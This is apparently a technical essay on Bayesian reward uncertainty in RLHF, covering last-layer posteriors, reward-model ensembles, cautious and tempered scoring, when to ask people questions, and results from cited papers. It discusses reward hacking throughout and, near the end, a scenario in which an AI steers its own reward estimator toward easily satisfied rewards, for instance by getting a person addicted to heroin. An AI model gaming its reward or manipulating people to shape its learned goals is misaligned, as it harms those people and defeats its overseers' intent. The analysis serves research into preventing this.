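To get a width for a language-model reward, a developer can freeze everything except the final layer and approximate the posterior of that layer's weights as normal. Its precision matrix is

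$$H = \eta \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top} + \tau^{-2} I,$$

where $p_i$ is the fitted probability for comparison $i$. If two answers' features differ by $d$, the variance of their reward gap is $d^{\top} H^{-1} d$. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a Bayesian last layer needs one pass through the model plus a calculation whose cost grows with the square of the number of features. The approximation ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves.

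Variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model reward by maximising the expected log likelihood minus a weight times the divergence from the prior. The weight is written $\eta$ in the paper but corresponds to $1/\eta$ in the notation used here, so a weight of 0.1 would count every comparison ten times.

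Their prior also pushes most of the reward's components towards zero, which is meant to remove superficial ones such as length. They report less reward hacking than with strong baselines. Such a prior can discard a length component that the choices do not support. But if annotators favour long answers, the component improves the fit, and it will stay in the reward given enough data.

A developer can also train an ensemble of reward models, for example on different resamples of the data, and treat them as draws from a posterior. Multiplying each member's loss by $\eta$ has no effect unless the training objective also has a prior term, because it doesn't move the minimum. The developer can instead train each member with random weights on the comparisons, as in the loss-likelihood bootstrap, but give the weights a variance of $1/\eta$ instead of 1. Multiplying the members' distances from their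 average by $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ is cruder but needs no retraining.

Training several large models is expensive, so some ensembles share one frozen language model and differ only in the final layer. They also tend to have few members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, large enough to hide the difference between $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$.

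### Combining uncertain rewards

A system that maximises average reward needs only the posterior mean of each option's reward. This remains true with the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, because that penalty does not depend on the reward. In the three-answer example with nearly even choices, the mean favours B at every exponent, so the system picks B whether it is 99.9999% or 51% sure that B is better.

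A cautious system lowers the score of answers whose reward is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive several common ways of doing this from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big],$$

where the average is over the posterior. Imagine an adversary who shifts the posterior to make an answer look as bad as possible, but who pays $\kappa$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence for doing so. The formula gives the average reward plus that payment under the adversary's best shift. When $\kappa$ is very large, $\tilde r$ is the mean. When it is close to zero, $\tilde r$ is the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives. For a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\kappa)$.

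They illustrate the rules with ten reward models, eight of which score an answer highly and two of which flag it as bad. If the scores are 2 and −2, the mean is 1.2.

| $\kappa$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below any that the models assigned. Hahami and colleagues point out this danger but still recommend the penalty as a default for small ensembles, which estimate the finer shape of the distribution poorly.

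They also propose setting $\kappa$ equal to the weight on the RLHF penalty to avoid tuning another parameter. They acknowledge that they do this for simplicity and that the two weights serve different purposes. A developer might want the policy to stay near its starting point for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the reward, so this default is only a convenient initial value.

The same work contains an optimistic version of the formula, which adds $\sigma^2/(2\kappa)$ instead of subtracting it. This version comes from treating $e^{r/\kappa}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal. Ordinary expected-reward maximisation doesn't require that step, and a system that used it would favour the answers whose rewards it was most uncertain about.

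The experimental evidence for caution comes from earlier work that Hahami and colleagues review. In 2024, Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum across an ensemble's reward estimates, or subtracting a variance penalty, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but noted that ensemble members can share the same failures, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

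### What tempering adds to caution

When the data outweigh the prior, tempering with exponent $\eta$ divides the posterior variance by $\eta$, so the penalty becomes $\sigma_1^2/(2\kappa\eta)$, where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance under ordinary updating. Halving $\eta$ then changes the penalty as much as halving $\kappa$ does. A developer who tunes $\kappa$ by trial and error will therefore largely cancel the effect of their choice of $\eta$.

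For a fixed $\kappa$, the exponent can change which answer the system chooses. Suppose that under ordinary updating one answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\kappa = 1$, their cautious scores are 0.955 and 0.895. At $\eta = 0.25$ they are 0.82 and 0.88. The system switches to the second answer, which is less uncertain, when $\eta$ falls below 0.4.

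Heavy tempering can also reduce the penalty on unfamiliar answers relative to familiar ones, because tempering widens the posterior only where there are data. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the comparisons contribute a precision of 100 for a familiar kind of answer and nothing for an unfamiliar kind. The variance for the familiar kind rises from 0.01 at $\eta = 1$ to 0.5 at $\eta = 0.01$, while the variance for the unfamiliar kind stays at 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the extra penalty on the unfamiliar answer falls from about 0.5 to 0.25. This smaller extra penalty is a drawback if reward hacking happens mostly on answers unlike the training data.

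In the three-answer example, B stays ahead of A even with caution. The two answers appear in the same number of comparisons and have the same prior, so their variances are equal at every exponent, and caution lowers both scores by the same amount.

Penalizing uncertainty also fails to remove a bias that all annotators share, but for a different reason: every plausible reward contains it. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, a preference for length adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the longer one. After 10,000 comparisons at $\eta = 0.1$, the estimated gap is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.065. With $\kappa = 1$, the variance penalty on the gap is only 0.002. Taking the lowest of five posterior draws of the gap would still leave the longer answer ahead by 0.42 on average.

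An exponent of about 0.007 would bring a gap of zero within two standard deviations. But a real difference in quality of the same size, learned from the same number of comparisons, would then be just as uncertain. The posterior contains no information about which gap is a bias, so a cautious rule has no basis for penalising one more than the other.

### Deferring and keeping options open

Tempering is more clearly useful when the system can wait. In the three-answer example, a system that acts only when it is at least 95% sure would choose B under ordinary updating but wait at $\eta = 0.1$, where it is 93% sure.

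A better rule compares the cost of asking with the expected loss from choosing wrongly. If B's lead over A has a normal posterior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the most that a perfectly reliable answer could be worth is

$$s\,\varphi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| $\eta$ | Probability that B is above A | Value of a perfect answer |
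|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | below 0.00000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.029 |

Under ordinary updating, the system would hardly ever calculate that a question is worth asking. At $\eta = 0.01$ it might, and an expert who can see A's merits would then correct the ranking. This is probably the best practical argument for tempering when the choice model is wrong, but it holds only if the system asks someone who does not share the original problem.

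*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a system that has learned two conflicting rewards. In one example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. One reward subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 and a one-hour flight for $9.

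With even odds on the two rewards, the five-hour flight has the best average reward, −35. If the assistant first asks Alice which reward is right, it can get −18 in either case, so asking is worth up to 17. An assistant that was certain of either reward would see no reason to ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also want the posterior to cover compromises between the two rewards, since Alice's real preference may be one of them.

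Tempering alone represents such a conflict poorly. Suppose two sources estimate the same reward gap as 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying their likelihoods gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Tempering with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the standard deviation to 1.1 but leaves the most probable value at 2, which neither source supports. A mixture that kept both estimates would represent the conflict better.

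They also describe a rule for irreversible actions. For each possible reward function, the system calculates how much an action would reduce the highest total reward it could still achieve. It averages these losses over the posterior and subtracts a multiple of the average from the action's value. If an action would make A permanently unavailable, the loss in the case where A is better gets almost no weight under ordinary updating, but a weight of 32% at $\eta = 0.01$.

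Krasheninnikov and colleagues' approach has a limit that also applies to tempering. If both sources agree on a behaviour, the system should usually be allowed to go ahead, or it would never do anything useful. But the behaviour they agree on may be undesirable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable trade-off between being informative and being robust.

### Choosing what to ask

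A common approach is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected divergence between the posterior after the answer and the belief before it. The ordinary calculation uses the choice model both to predict the answer and to learn from it, so a wrong model can lead to uninformative questions as well as wrong conclusions.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a Gibbs loss in both places. For a question with two possible answers and log loss, their score works as follows:

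1. For each possible answer $y$, average $P(y \mid r)^{\eta}$ over the current posterior.
2. Rescale the two averages to sum to 1, and use them as the weights of the two answers.
3. Compute the tempered posterior after each answer and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current one.
4. Average the divergences using the weights, and ask the question with the highest result.

As $\eta$ approaches zero, so does the score of every question, because a learner that ignores answers gains nothing from them.

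The experiments cover four problems. In the one closest to reward learning, an agent compares two baskets of three goods and marks a preference on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. The learner asks ten questions and uses an exponent of 0.6. In one test, 40% of the answers were shifted in the same direction, and in another the answers were much noisier than in the learner's model. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs, with standard errors between about 0.01 and 0.03.

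| Questions chosen by | Updating | Correct model | Shifted answers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | Ordinary | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs information gain | Tempered | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random choice | Tempered | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary information gain | Tempered | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

With shifted answers, the tempered method did clearly better than the ordinary one. But random questions did about as well as carefully chosen ones and took 80 minutes of computing, compared with more than two hours. These results therefore support tempered updating much more than the new way of choosing questions. Choosing questions as if the learner would update normally, and then tempering, gave worse averages than asking at random in two of the three tests and about the same in the third.

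In the other problems, a loss designed to resist outliers often did better than tempering, but that loss requires a gradient with respect to the observation, so it does not apply to choices between two options. In a drug-dosing problem with an exponent of 0.2, the tempered learner's predictions got worse as it collected more contaminated data. In a linear regression with a prior far from the truth, lowering the exponent slowed learning and made predictions worse.

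Barlas and colleagues say that their tests cover outliers and wrong noise, but not errors in the form of the model. A model that omits people's preference for long answers has an error of form, so these results do not show that the method would help in that case. Barlas and colleagues also note that few methods exist for setting the exponent before any data are available. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives a similar tempered update by assuming a worst case. It also leaves the choice of exponent open, and it warns that the questions may be too conservative.

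Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, predict the answers with a separate, more flexible "designer distribution". This distribution never has to be fitted to the results, so it can be too flexible to be useful for learning. In reward learning, it could give every pair its own probability without requiring one reward to explain them all. Barlas and colleagues object that designers often have no distribution they know is close to the truth.

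The choice of questions can also change the best-fitting reward, which a fixed exponent cannot do. In the original three-answer example, where people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward puts B ahead by 0.13 when the learner asks about each pair equally often. If 80% of the questions are about A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A leads by 0.31. A learner that looks for close calls would ask about A and B often and could end up with the right order. If the majority were wrong about A and B, asking about them often would make the error worse.

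A system can also choose questions about what it has learned poorly. *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from demonstrations and checks which features the person taught well. It keeps the posterior narrow for those features and makes it flat for the poorly taught ones, then chooses questions by information gain. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. A single exponent would have widened the posterior for the well-taught features too, so the system would have wasted questions on them.

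### Tempered beliefs and the value of asking

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the average of the possible posteriors before seeing an answer equals the current belief. This property, called conservation of expected evidence, generally does not hold for tempered updating. Suppose a learner is 80% sure of one of two rewards, so the odds are 4 to 1, and then receives a signal that indicates the right reward 90% of the time. Ordinary updating multiplies or divides the odds by 9, while tempering with $\eta = 0.5$ multiplies or divides them by 3.

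| | Ordinary | Tempered |
|---|---|---|
| Belief if the signal agrees (probability 0.74) | 0.973 | 0.923 |
| Belief if the signal disagrees (probability 0.26) | 0.308 | 0.571 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The tempered learner expects that asking a question will make it more confident in what it already believes, which distorts the value of the question. Suppose the system earns 1 if it acts on the right reward and 0 otherwise. Without the signal, it expects to earn 0.80. An ordinary learner would change its mind if the signal disagreed, which raises its expected payoff to 0.90, so the question is worth 0.10.

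The tempered learner's confidence stays above 50% whatever the signal, so it never changes its action and the question is worth nothing to it. But if it values the question by its average future confidence, it will give up as much as 0.03 to get an answer.

The learner gets this wrong because it predicts the signal as if it were 90% accurate but learns from it as if it were less accurate. The weights of Barlas and colleagues fix the problem in this case by giving the two outcomes probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, which returns the average belief to 0.80. The learner then behaves exactly like an ordinary one that treats the signal as 75% accurate. If that is the signal's real accuracy, the tempered learner is right to keep its original choice, and a learner that treated the signal as 90% accurate would ask and do worse, with a payoff of 0.75.

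The repair is not exact for every question. Suppose the learner gives even odds to two candidate rewards, one that rates two answers equally and one that rates them 3 apart. At $\eta = 0.5$, its average belief in the first candidate after the question is 54% instead of 50%, even with the new weights. Barlas and colleagues prove that their score equals a standard measure of information plus the divergence between this average belief and the current one. The divergence makes up about 6% of the score here, although it doesn't reflect anything the learner has learned.

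A more capable system might exploit such a mismatch. The online essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the rule for updating matters far more than the prior. A commenter on the essay describes a system in which an estimator infers the reward by a fixed rule and an actor tries to maximise the final estimate. The actor would do best by steering the estimator towards rewards that are easy to satisfy, for instance by getting a person addicted to heroin so that they ask for more. An actor could not expect to gain by steering its own beliefs if those beliefs conserved expected evidence.

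A wrong choice model can create this opportunity without tempering. Tempering creates it even when the choice model is right, if the actor predicts people's answers accurately but the estimator discounts them. To fix this, the commenter proposes that the system maximise expected reward under its prior, so that the same beliefs guide learning and acting. A tempered learner would then judge a question by how much it improves the final decision, using predictions consistent with the tempered update.

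### Guarantees for learners that choose their own data

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a reinforcement learner that uses tempered updates, which they call tempered aggregation. In each round, the learner chooses how to act by weighing its possible loss of reward against what it would learn, observes the result, and updates its distribution over models with an exponent of 1/3. With $N$ candidate models, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds, compared with the best policy, is with probability at least $1 - \delta$ no more than

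$$T \cdot D(\gamma) + 10\,\gamma \log(N/\delta).$$

Here $D(\gamma)$ measures how hard it is to learn and earn reward at the same time, and $\gamma$ sets how much the learner values information. If $D(\gamma)$ is at most $d/\gamma$, the average loss per round with the best $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d \log(N/\delta)/T}$.

The same kind of update works for learning from preferences, where the learner's observations include the person's choice, but the guarantee still assumes the choice model is correct.

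In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry posterior converges even when the learner picks the pairs, provided it sometimes picks at random. They use the Pólya-Gamma sampler to rank items such as school essays. In simulations with low to moderate noise, asking about the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, choosing the pair expected to separate the items' estimated scores most clearly worked better.

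Replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses in a moderately noisy setting hardly changed the ranking, even without tempering. Coin tosses favour neither option, so an ordinary posterior can often average them out, but it cannot average out a shared bias.
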